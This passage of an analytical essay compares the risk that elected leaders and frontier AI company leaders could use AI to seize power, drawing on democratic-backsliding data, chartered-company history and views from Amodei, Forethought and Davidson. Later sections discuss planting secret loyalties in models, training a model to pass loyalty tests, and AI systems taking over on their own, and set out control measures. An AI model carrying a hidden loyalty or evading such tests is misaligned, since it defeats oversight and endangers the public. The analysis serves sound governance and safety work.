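Differences between the samples explain part of the gap. V-Dem's figure covers only declines still under way in 2025, so it leaves out countries that have recovered, such as South Korea. It also leaves out Russia and Turkey, whose declines ended in stable autocracies. Many of the richer democracies on V-Dem's list joined it only recently. The list includes Britain, the United States and seven European Union members, and of these nine only Hungary has become an autocracy so far.

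Spread over ten years, a 27% chance of breakdown is about 3% a year, and a 54% chance is about 7.5%. Even the lower rate is 20 times the rate for rich democracies in general. The United States is both a rich democracy and a declining one, and more data on either group can't settle which is the better guide. I would put its risk somewhere between the two, because wealth has protected most declining democracies but not Hungary.

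### The East India Company

The English East India Company is the clearest case of a company seizing power. Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and later charters let it raise troops and wage war. For 150 years it was mainly a trading company with fortified ports.

In 1757, one of its officers, Robert Clive, led about 3,000 men against the ruler of Bengal, whose army was many times larger. Clive had secretly won over several powerful bankers and one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar. At the battle of Plassey, Mir Jafar's troops stood aside, and the company then made him ruler. As in the military coups that Singh studied, a small force was enough because most of the other side didn't fight.

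In 1765, the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, which had at least 20 million people. The company had helped to defeat his forces the year before. It used the taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more land for it to tax. It kept collecting taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed more than a million people by most estimates. By the early nineteenth century, the company had around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, more than the British army had in peacetime.

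Parliament took control of the company very slowly:

- In 1773 it lent the nearly bankrupt company £1.4 million and imposed rules on how it governed.
- In 1784 it put the company's political decisions under a government board.
- In 1813 it ended the company's monopoly of trade with India, and in 1833 it made the company stop trading altogether. The company carried on governing India on Britain's behalf.
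- In 1858 the Crown took over its territories and its army, after most of the Indian regiments in the company's Bengal army had mutinied or been disarmed the year before.

This took 85 years, partly because letters took about six months each way, so officers in India could finish a conquest before London heard it had begun. Many members of Parliament also owned company shares or had made fortunes in India. But the company needed loans, obedient soldiers and, from the late eighteenth century, a new charter every 20 years. Parliament could tighten the terms at each renewal, whereas no AI company has to renew its right to operate in this way.

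The East India Company governed in its own name, though with a royal charter and help from the British navy and army. It never tried to take over Britain. It had no dominant founder. Shareholders elected its 24 directors, and Parliament investigated Robert Clive after he returned home. Its history is therefore better evidence of what a company with an army can do than of how one ambitious owner would act.

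### A founder in office, and three later companies

Cecil Rhodes is a closer match for a modern founder. His British South Africa Company received a royal charter in 1889 and later governed what are now Zimbabwe and Zambia. In 1890 he also became prime minister of the Cape Colony, which made him both an elected leader and a company founder. He then helped plan an uprising against the neighbouring Transvaal republic. At the end of 1895 his associate Leander Starr Jameson invaded with about 500 men, most of them company police. The uprising did not happen, Jameson surrendered within days, and Rhodes had to resign as prime minister. His company continued to rule its own territories until the 1920s.

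Samuel Zemurray, an American banana trader, overthrew the government of Honduras without an army of his own. In 1911 he financed a ship, weapons and mercenaries for a former president, Manuel Bonilla, although US officials had warned him not to interfere. Bonilla regained power and rewarded Zemurray with land and tax concessions. Zemurray influenced the new government but didn't rule.

United Fruit, the company Zemurray later ran, acted through the US government in Guatemala. President Jacobo Árbenz had taken much of the company's unused land for his land reform, and it lobbied hard against him in Washington. In 1954 the CIA organised a small invasion by Guatemalan exiles, supported by a few planes and a propaganda radio station. Guatemala's army refused to defend Árbenz, and he resigned. Historians disagree about how much the lobbying mattered, because US leaders also feared communism. Within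 a week of Árbenz's resignation, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit for breaking competition law, so the company clearly didn't control the US government.

The American telephone company ITT had even less power over events in Chile, and never governed anything there. In 1970 it offered the CIA up to $1 million to help stop the socialist Salvador Allende from becoming president. The CIA declined the money but advised ITT on how to fund Allende's conservative opponent. Allende took office anyway, and Chile's armed forces overthrew him in 1973. A US Senate investigation found no evidence of direct American involvement in the coup, though the US government had spent years trying to weaken Allende.

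Such companies would hardly appear in coup registers. The 2023 version of the Cline Center's data has a category for foreign-backed coups but none for company-backed ones, so a search for corporate plots will find nothing even if there were some.

### What can we learn from zero cases?

As far as I know, no head of a large modern company has used the company to take control of a state. We can estimate an upper limit on the risk from this record if we assume that every leader-year (one leader in charge for one year) carries the same risk p. The chance of seeing no takeovers in n leader-years is then (1 − p)^n. That chance is below 5% if p is above roughly 3/n, so we can be fairly confident that p is no higher than 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

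The result depends almost entirely on which leaders we count. The table uses round numbers.

| Leaders counted | Leader-years with no takeover | Upper bound on annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 frontier AI companies over 5 years | 50 | 6% |
| 50 large technology companies over 30 years | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| The 500 largest companies over 50 years | 25,000 | 0.012% |

These are upper bounds, and the true risk could be close to zero. But the record of frontier AI companies alone can't rule out that their leaders are more likely to seize power than elected ones. Lowering the upper bound to 0.8%, the rate for elected leaders, would take 375 leader-years without a takeover. Lowering it to 0.15%, the rate for rich democracies, would take 2,000. With ten companies, that means more than 37 years and 200 years, respectively.

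Including ordinary large companies greatly lowers the bound, but the lower figure applies only if AI companies are like supermarkets and car makers in the ways that matter. If we instead count only companies that had their own armies, we do find takeovers. The English East India Company, the Dutch East India Company and Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company all came to rule territory, although charters from their governments made this possible.

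The bounds are also per person, and there are several company leaders for each president. If ten company leaders each had an annual risk of only 0.015%, their combined risk would match that of a president with a 0.15% annual risk. The record of technology companies is far from enough to rule out a 0.015% risk per leader. The record of the 500 largest companies is barely enough, and only if we ignore everything that is new about AI.

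Georgia's democracy has recently broken down under a party founded by a billionaire, Bidzina Ivanishvili. I count this as a takeover by elected politicians because he gained power through elections and government rather than through a company's staff or technology.

### Does this history still apply?

The main argument for relying on history is that incumbents have seized power many times, in many countries, with methods that would still work. AI would add to the powers incumbents already have. Companies have had plenty of reasons to overthrow governments, which have taxed them, broken them up and seized their property, but companies in rich countries have nearly always responded with lawyers and lobbyists. People who expect AI companies to behave differently are predicting something without a close precedent, and such predictions are usually wrong.

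But the companies that ruled territory had soldiers, and ITT, despite having money and a motive, did not. Other companies may therefore have stayed out of power mainly because they lacked armed force. If AI gave a company its own armed force, the East India Company would be a better precedent than ITT. The East India Company's soldiers eventually mutinied, but machines loyal to a company leader might never do so.

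The East India Company conquered distant states with divided rulers, and its own government mostly did not intervene. By contrast, a frontier AI company has its headquarters and many of its data centres where the police in its home country can reach them. The historical cases suggest that a company would be more likely to take over a small, weak country abroad than its own. Much of the worry about AI companies is that they might take over a powerful state, which no company has done.

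AI could also make elected leaders more successful at seizing power than they have been. Hern and Jacob, in *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, studied 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which a leader who was weakening democracy, or his party, sought re-election. The leader or party lost 41% of the elections held in democracies and 16% of those in autocracies. Voters therefore have their best chance of removing such a leader early, while the country is still a democracy, and AI might help him win those early elections.

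Leaders also fail through their own mistakes. *Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived a leader's attempt to dismantle them with similar ones that didn't. Where democracy survived, the leader had made serious errors, such as major policy blunders. *Leaders’ experience and the transition from populism to dictatorship* finds that populists rarely become full dictators and argues that politically experienced ones are better at capturing state institutions. A good AI adviser could help a leader avoid blunders and make up for inexperience. A founder who knows little about politics would benefit more from this than a veteran president, though opponents could use AI advisers too.

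AI may change the safety of rich democracies more than any other part of this record. Researchers don't agree on why wealth protects democracy, but one plausible reason is that a rich economy needs millions of skilled people who are hard to coerce. If AI did most of their work, a country could become much richer while its rulers needed its people less. The 0.15% figure would then be far too low.

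Until machines can do the job that Yoon's soldiers were reluctant to do, past rates are a reasonable guide to how likely incumbents and company leaders are to seize power. After that, the rate for incumbents becomes a rough starting point, and we can infer very little about company leaders from the absence of corporate coups.

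## Where those who compare the two disagree

Few people have directly compared elected leaders with AI company leaders. Most related comparisons are between other pairs, such as states and companies, or a public AI project and a private one. Some of the apparent disagreements arise because people are comparing different things, while others depend on facts that nobody yet knows.

### Amodei's ranking

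In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei listed those he feared might use AI to seize power, "in order of severity": the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with competitive AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies.

Amodei looks at who has the most access to AI, who starts with the most political power and who has a history of repression. China's government meets all three conditions. Democracies normally have safeguards against using their armies and spies on their own citizens, but Amodei thinks AI could get round them because it takes so few people to operate, and he says some are already eroding. AI companies have the models, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. But because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, much of what they would need to do to seize power would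 be illegal or at least very suspicious. He gives brainwashing their users as an example of something they could do.

Amodei's list only loosely supports the view that elected leaders are more likely than company leaders to seize power. It ranks states rather than the people who run them, and a democracy's AI could be misused by a general instead of a president. The ranking is also by "severity", which combines how likely a takeover is with how bad it would be.

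The third place is the hardest to defend. Those countries don't train frontier models, so their governments would have to seize data centres and run someone else's AI on them, whereas the companies already have the data centres and the AI. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it "curious" that companies came last and thought Amodei was severely limited in what he could say publicly.

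Amodei's criteria explain his ranking, since those governments have police and armies and companies don't. But he also warned that whoever leads in AI could use it to build better AI and become very hard to catch. He applied this warning to countries, although the research would happen inside a company. If he had applied it to companies too, he might have ranked them higher.

Amodei admitted that it was awkward for the head of an AI company to write about this danger. He has an interest in ranking governments above companies, because that ranking helps Anthropic argue for keeping some control over its models, and the company was arguing with the Pentagon about that control when the essay appeared. His interest doesn't make the ranking wrong, and he did write that the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny.

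### Trusting neither

By June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treated the two more equally. He worried that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies" and wanted checks on each. He cited the East India Company and America's Gilded Age as cases in which companies captured a state or came to resemble one.

His remedies were more detailed for governments. He wanted oversight of autonomous weapons by courts and legislatures, a ban on using them domestically, and an end to the purchase of Americans' data for bulk surveillance. He also wanted anyone facing legal action by the government to have AI at least as good as the government's.

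For companies, Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The list doesn't include hidden loyalty to a person, so a model built to serve its developer's chief executive could pass unless the tests for loss of control happened to catch it. Amodei also called for more separation of power inside AI companies and offered Anthropic's own trust as an example.

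In September an interviewer asked Dario Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to the government. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he replied that a single government could abuse it "just as easily as a single company could". He preferred some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments. The newsletter Obsolete printed more of the exchange, in which he said this would be "the work of years".

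The September remark doesn't necessarily contradict the January list. The remark was about how easily someone could abuse AI, which depends mostly on opportunity and the chance of success, while the list also reflects who has a record of repression. Amodei may also have changed his mind. He didn't call governments the greater danger, even though the government had since tried to punish his company, which gave him more reason to. But the remark was also a convenient reason for not handing Anthropic over.

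### The case for a government-led project

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the strong assumption that AI might improve so quickly that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes a de facto world government. Somebody would then have to decide whom the AI obeys, and in a private company that decision would by default fall to the chief executive or the governing bodies.

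Forethought thinks the first option would probably lead to autocracy. The second could too, because a chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once he had the AI. Even if the board kept control, the company's largest shareholders would hold power over the world. Corporate governance was not designed or tested for controlling political power, whereas democracy is the best method anyone has tried. Forethought also expects the government to step in anyway, and would rather it did so with a plan than in haste.

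Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because its home government starts with far more force, can watch what the company is doing and can take it over. The case for a government-led project is mainly about who would hold the power and how legitimate their rule would be, not about whether company leaders are likelier to seize power.

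Forethought also holds these views weakly. It published the note as unfinished work and says it isn't claiming that a government-led project is best overall.

A serious objection to a government-led project is that in practice a few officials would lead it, and they could bend the AI to their own purposes just as a chief executive could. Democracies have a good record of controlling leaders who needed thousands of people to carry out their orders, but they have never had to control one who could gain nearly unlimited power in a few months with hardly any help.

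Forethought proposes sharing the project among several democracies, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The members would have to renegotiate the whole arrangement after a set number of years, as those of the satellite organisation Intelsat once did.

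One reason for leaving out other countries is that, in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%. That is much better, but nearly a third of people in the countries meant to prevent a dictatorship still might not object to one.

An AI project shared by several countries is a good defence against one bad president but a weaker one against the people running the project, because the countries' ministers may all depend on the same engineers to tell them whom the AI obeys.

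Davidson told Filan that a very carefully designed central project could be safer than the present situation, in which little restrains the companies or stops a president from demanding AI without safeguards. But he thought several regulated projects would be safer still, because their AI systems could check each other for hidden loyalties.

### The case for fearing the leading company

Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI risk, makes the strongest case for worrying about companies. It argues that just as police need cars to catch criminals who drive, they will increasingly need AI to catch criminals who use it. This dependence is manageable while several companies sell models of similar quality. But if one company's model becomes far better than the rest, the police and the army may depend on it for protection against every threat, including the company that made it.

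The company could then plant a secret loyalty in the government's AI or keep its best model to itself. According to the blog, a lead of a few months would plausibly be enough if AI starts to accelerate AI research very quickly.

This argument concerns what a company leader could do rather than what he is likely to do. It also depends on the government failing to act in time, although Forethought expects governments to act. The disagreement is partly about how quickly a government would respond. It can take over a company within days once it knows that it must, but it could take months to find out.

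Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos is a mild version of the same problem. The 2026 forum post *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos* calls the restriction sensible because it gave defenders time to repair their software. But the restriction also let a private company decide whose systems were important enough to protect. The first partners included Apple, Google and the bank JP Morgan Chase.

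The writer expects rivals to catch up quickly, so a single company's advantage may not last. Once such models are common, a small group of plotters with little technical skill could disrupt a country's computer systems at a critical moment. That would help plotters of every kind, including those outside governments and AI companies.

### Davidson's 10%

Davidson has given the best-known estimate, a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States. He told Filan that the number was "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that only a few companies would develop superintelligent AI, and that either they or the government would control it with few effective checks. That left two uncertain steps: whether a company leader would do something egregious, and whether his plan would work. He suggested about 40% for each:

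0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

This gives 16%. The likely conditions would need a combined probability of about 63% to bring the estimate down to 10%, but Davidson didn't calculate that figure. He said only that the answer was somewhere around 10%.

He then noticed that his estimate should perhaps be higher, because there are two routes and he might need to add their probabilities. If each had an independent 10% chance of producing a coup, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With 16% for each, it would be about 29%. His reasoning therefore supports anything from 10% to nearly 30%, even if both guesses of 40% are right.

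He described both of those guesses as being about a company leader. He gave no separate number for a president, and when he compared the routes he said only that there were "things on both sides of the ledger". His 10% therefore doesn't show that either group is likelier to seize power.

He also gave Filan no time limit. Nathan Labenz, introducing another interview with Davidson, Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, put his estimate at roughly 10% over the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% without AI. According to Labenz, Davidson thinks most of the danger will come after AI has become extremely powerful and before institutions have adapted, so the risk would not be spread evenly at about 0.35% a year.

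Davidson's 2% estimate may be too low. The historical rate for rich democracies, 0.15% a year, would add up to about 4% over 30 years. The two figures may differ because the historical rate includes gradual takeovers that Davidson may not have counted as coups.

He is much more worried about countries that are already autocratic. He told Filan that rulers like those of China and Russia have taken at least half of the steps, and that he sometimes feels hopeless about stopping them from taking the rest.

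### People who reject the choice

Some people see little point in ranking the two groups because they doubt that either could seize power this way. Forethought itself considers it possible that AI progress will meet bottlenecks, competitors will soon catch up and existing governments will cope. In that case, nobody would gain enough of an advantage to replace the people whose cooperation they would need to seize power.

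One doubt Amodei considered was that nuclear weapons would deter an AI-powered conqueror. He replied that AI might help an attacker find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Nuclear deterrence matters little for a self-coup, since a president who turns on his own parliament wouldn't face nuclear retaliation.

The other doubt, which Filan also raised with Davidson, was that defenders would have AI too. Amodei answered much as Davidson had, that defenders' AI can stop an attacker only if it is about as good as the attacker's. By this reasoning, the sceptic is right as long as the leading models remain similarly capable.

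A different objection is that AI systems might take over by themselves. Zvi argues that anyone who controls an AI capable of taking over can take over too, but he worries more that nobody will control it. If he is right, it matters less whether a president or a founder gave the first order. Davidson puts the chance of a takeover by AI itself at about 10% too, so he doesn't think either danger makes the other unimportant.

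The most political objection, made by Obsolete, is that nobody voted to build a technology that could replace human labour. Obsolete argues that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build it at all, so asking people how AI should behave isn't enough. Anthropic once helped to gather the views of about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude, but it decided what to do with the answers. Obsolete compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who invents nuclear weapons and is merely open to letting governments have a say in their use.

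Obsolete also claims that voters would reject the technology if asked. They might, but it supports this claim with rhetorical questions rather than evidence. Amodei told CBS News that a complete ban would deprive people of medical cures and wouldn't stop authoritarian countries from building the technology.

The objection about timing is harder for him to answer. In January he wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, and in September he said joint oversight by governments would take years. If both are true, the AI could arrive before the oversight. A company leader would then hold power over people who never agreed to it, while a president has at least won an election. That makes the company leader's power less legitimate, but it doesn't show that he is likelier than a president to seize more.

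### The facts that would settle it

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions.

**How far ahead will one company get, and for how long?** The leading AI companies are still only a few months apart. But if AI made research 12 times faster, a three-month lead would be equivalent to a three-year lead today. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. To seize power, a company would also have to keep its lead for longer than the government took to notice it and respond.

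**When will armies automate?** Davidson told the interviewer Gus Docker that he expects armies to automate surprisingly soon, because no country wants to fall behind its rivals. Early automation would help presidents most. If AI automates AI research before armies automate, company leaders would have more time to prepare.

Those who compare the two disagree about whether auditors can detect hidden loyalties in AI systems. If they can, a company leader loses his best way to infiltrate the army, but a president who openly demands obedience is unaffected.

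**How healthy is the country's democracy?** Strong courts and parties restrain a president much more than they restrain a secret plot inside a company. The stronger these institutions are, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from companies.

**Does legal but unchecked rule count as seizing power?** Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every public conversation, and AI could use the recordings to work out who is disloyal. He also thinks surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without the takeover ever becoming obvious. Anyone who counts this as seizing power will be more worried about governments. But they should then also count a company legally shaping what hundreds of millions of people believe.

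**Would the two act together?** According to the forum post on Mythos, plotters would try to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever company controls the best AI. A president might find this easier than building the AI himself. If most plots would need both groups, comparing how likely each is to act alone leaves out most of the danger.

### Which assumptions reverse the ranking

The three-factor formula (opportunity, attempt and success) can show how much each answer matters. Every number in the table is invented. Each result is the chance that someone in the group seizes power in one rich democracy over ten years.

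| Assumption | Incumbents | Company leaders | Likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% × 10% × 30% = 0.9% | 10% × 10% × 20% = 0.2% | Incumbents |
| One company gets far ahead | 0.9% | 50% × 10% × 40% = 2% | Company leaders |
| The army automates early | 60% × 10% × 60% = 3.6% | 0.2% | Incumbents |
| Nobody can detect hidden loyalties | 0.9% | 10% × 20% × 60% = 1.2% | Company leaders, narrowly |
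| Democracy is unusually healthy | 30% × 3% × 10% = 0.09% | 0.2% | Company leaders |
| Legal but unchecked rule counts | 60% × 20% × 50% = 6% | 20% × 20% × 30% = 1.2% | Incumbents |

With the starting values, incumbents are 4.5 times as likely to seize power. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a 4.5-fold increase in any one of the company leaders' factors would produce a tie, such as a rise in their chance of an opportunity from 10% to 45%. Nobody knows any of these factors to within a multiple of 4.5, so the evidence doesn't support a confident ranking in either direction.

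The assumptions also affect each other. An automated army helps a president, but a company leader could also take it over. Suppose the army automates early and one company gets so far ahead that its leader's chance of success rises to 80%. The figure for company leaders is then 50% × 10% × 80%, or 4%, which is close to the incumbents' 3.6% even though early automation seemed to favour presidents.

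Joint plots don't belong to either group alone. Suppose a president and a company leader have a 20% chance of an opportunity to act together, a 5% chance of using it and a 60% chance of then succeeding. The risk of a successful joint plot is then 0.6%, three times the starting estimate for company leaders acting alone. Adding this to both groups' risk doesn't change which group is likelier to seize power, but it makes safeguards against such an alliance much more valuable.

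### What the ranking changes in policy

Which group is likelier to seize power matters most when a safeguard against one gives power to the other. The clearest example is a government takeover of the leading AI companies, which would make the country safer only if company leaders are a greater danger than the president who gains their power.

The same problem arises with smaller powers. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only for the four dangers he named and with safeguards against political favouritism. Without these limits, a president could approve the models of companies that helped him and block those of companies that refused. Someone more afraid of company leaders might accept that risk so that a regulator could act quickly on a vague suspicion.

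Competition among several equally good companies makes it harder for any one of their leaders to dominate, but it also gives a president more alternatives if one company refuses him. Planned Obsolescence adds that a tight race leaves less time to make AI safe. A government that wants to keep the companies level therefore needs safety rules that apply to all of them, or each will be tempted to skip precautions to keep up.

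The ranking can also guide spending, but some safeguards can become urgent whether someone worries more about presidents or companies. These include rules about whom military robots obey, if an army is about to buy robots that can replace soldiers, and inspections of a company's internal models, if that company suddenly pulls ahead. Governments can watch for both changes without first agreeing on who is more dangerous.

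### Measures that guard against both

Many of the best safeguards are useful whether elected leaders or company founders are likelier to seize power. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". Requiring many people to cooperate before an army's machines can act would obstruct a president, as well as a company leader who had corrupted one commander or one system.

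Davidson suggested putting two companies' AI systems in each military robot, one to control it and one able to shut it down. A company leader would then have to corrupt a rival's AI as well as his own. A president would need obedient systems from both suppliers, which is harder than getting them from one. This costs more, and a faulty or hacked system might switch off the robots during a battle. It also fails if the two companies collude.

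Inside a company, the people who train a model shouldn't be able to see the tests for hidden loyalties, because they could train it to pass. Davidson also favours exercises in which one team plants a secret loyalty and another tries to find it, to show how good the tests are before anyone relies on them. The testers should look for loyalty to the president as well as the chief executive, and should be able to report to the legislature and the courts as well as the executive branch.

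Governments and outside inspectors could also monitor how companies and public agencies use very large amounts of computing power. Davidson thinks this would help catch both human plotters and AI systems acting on their own. It would be especially useful against an alliance between a president and a company, provided the inspectors didn't answer to either.

The most ambitious measure is to build AI that obeys the law rather than any person. This would keep a president from having an obedient army and make it harder for a company leader to use his own AI in a plot. But the law is often unclear. Filan joked that he was only 90% sure the US Air Force was constitutional, because the Constitution mentions only an army and a navy. He also noted that the United States began with an illegal rebellion, so machines that always enforced the law might prevent some good changes as well as coups.

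Davidson agreed that this was a real problem. Once an army consists of machines, their designers will have decided in advance what it does in a constitutional crisis, for instance if California tried to leave the country. He suggested that the AI could act as it expects the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were being reasonable and acting in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, judges who joined a coup could bring the army with them. But an AI that decides whether judges are acting in good faith has a great deal of power itself, and whoever trains it could influence that decision. A legislature would therefore need to settle as many of these cases as it could before the army bought the machines, and have people outside both the government and the company test how the AI handles the rest.
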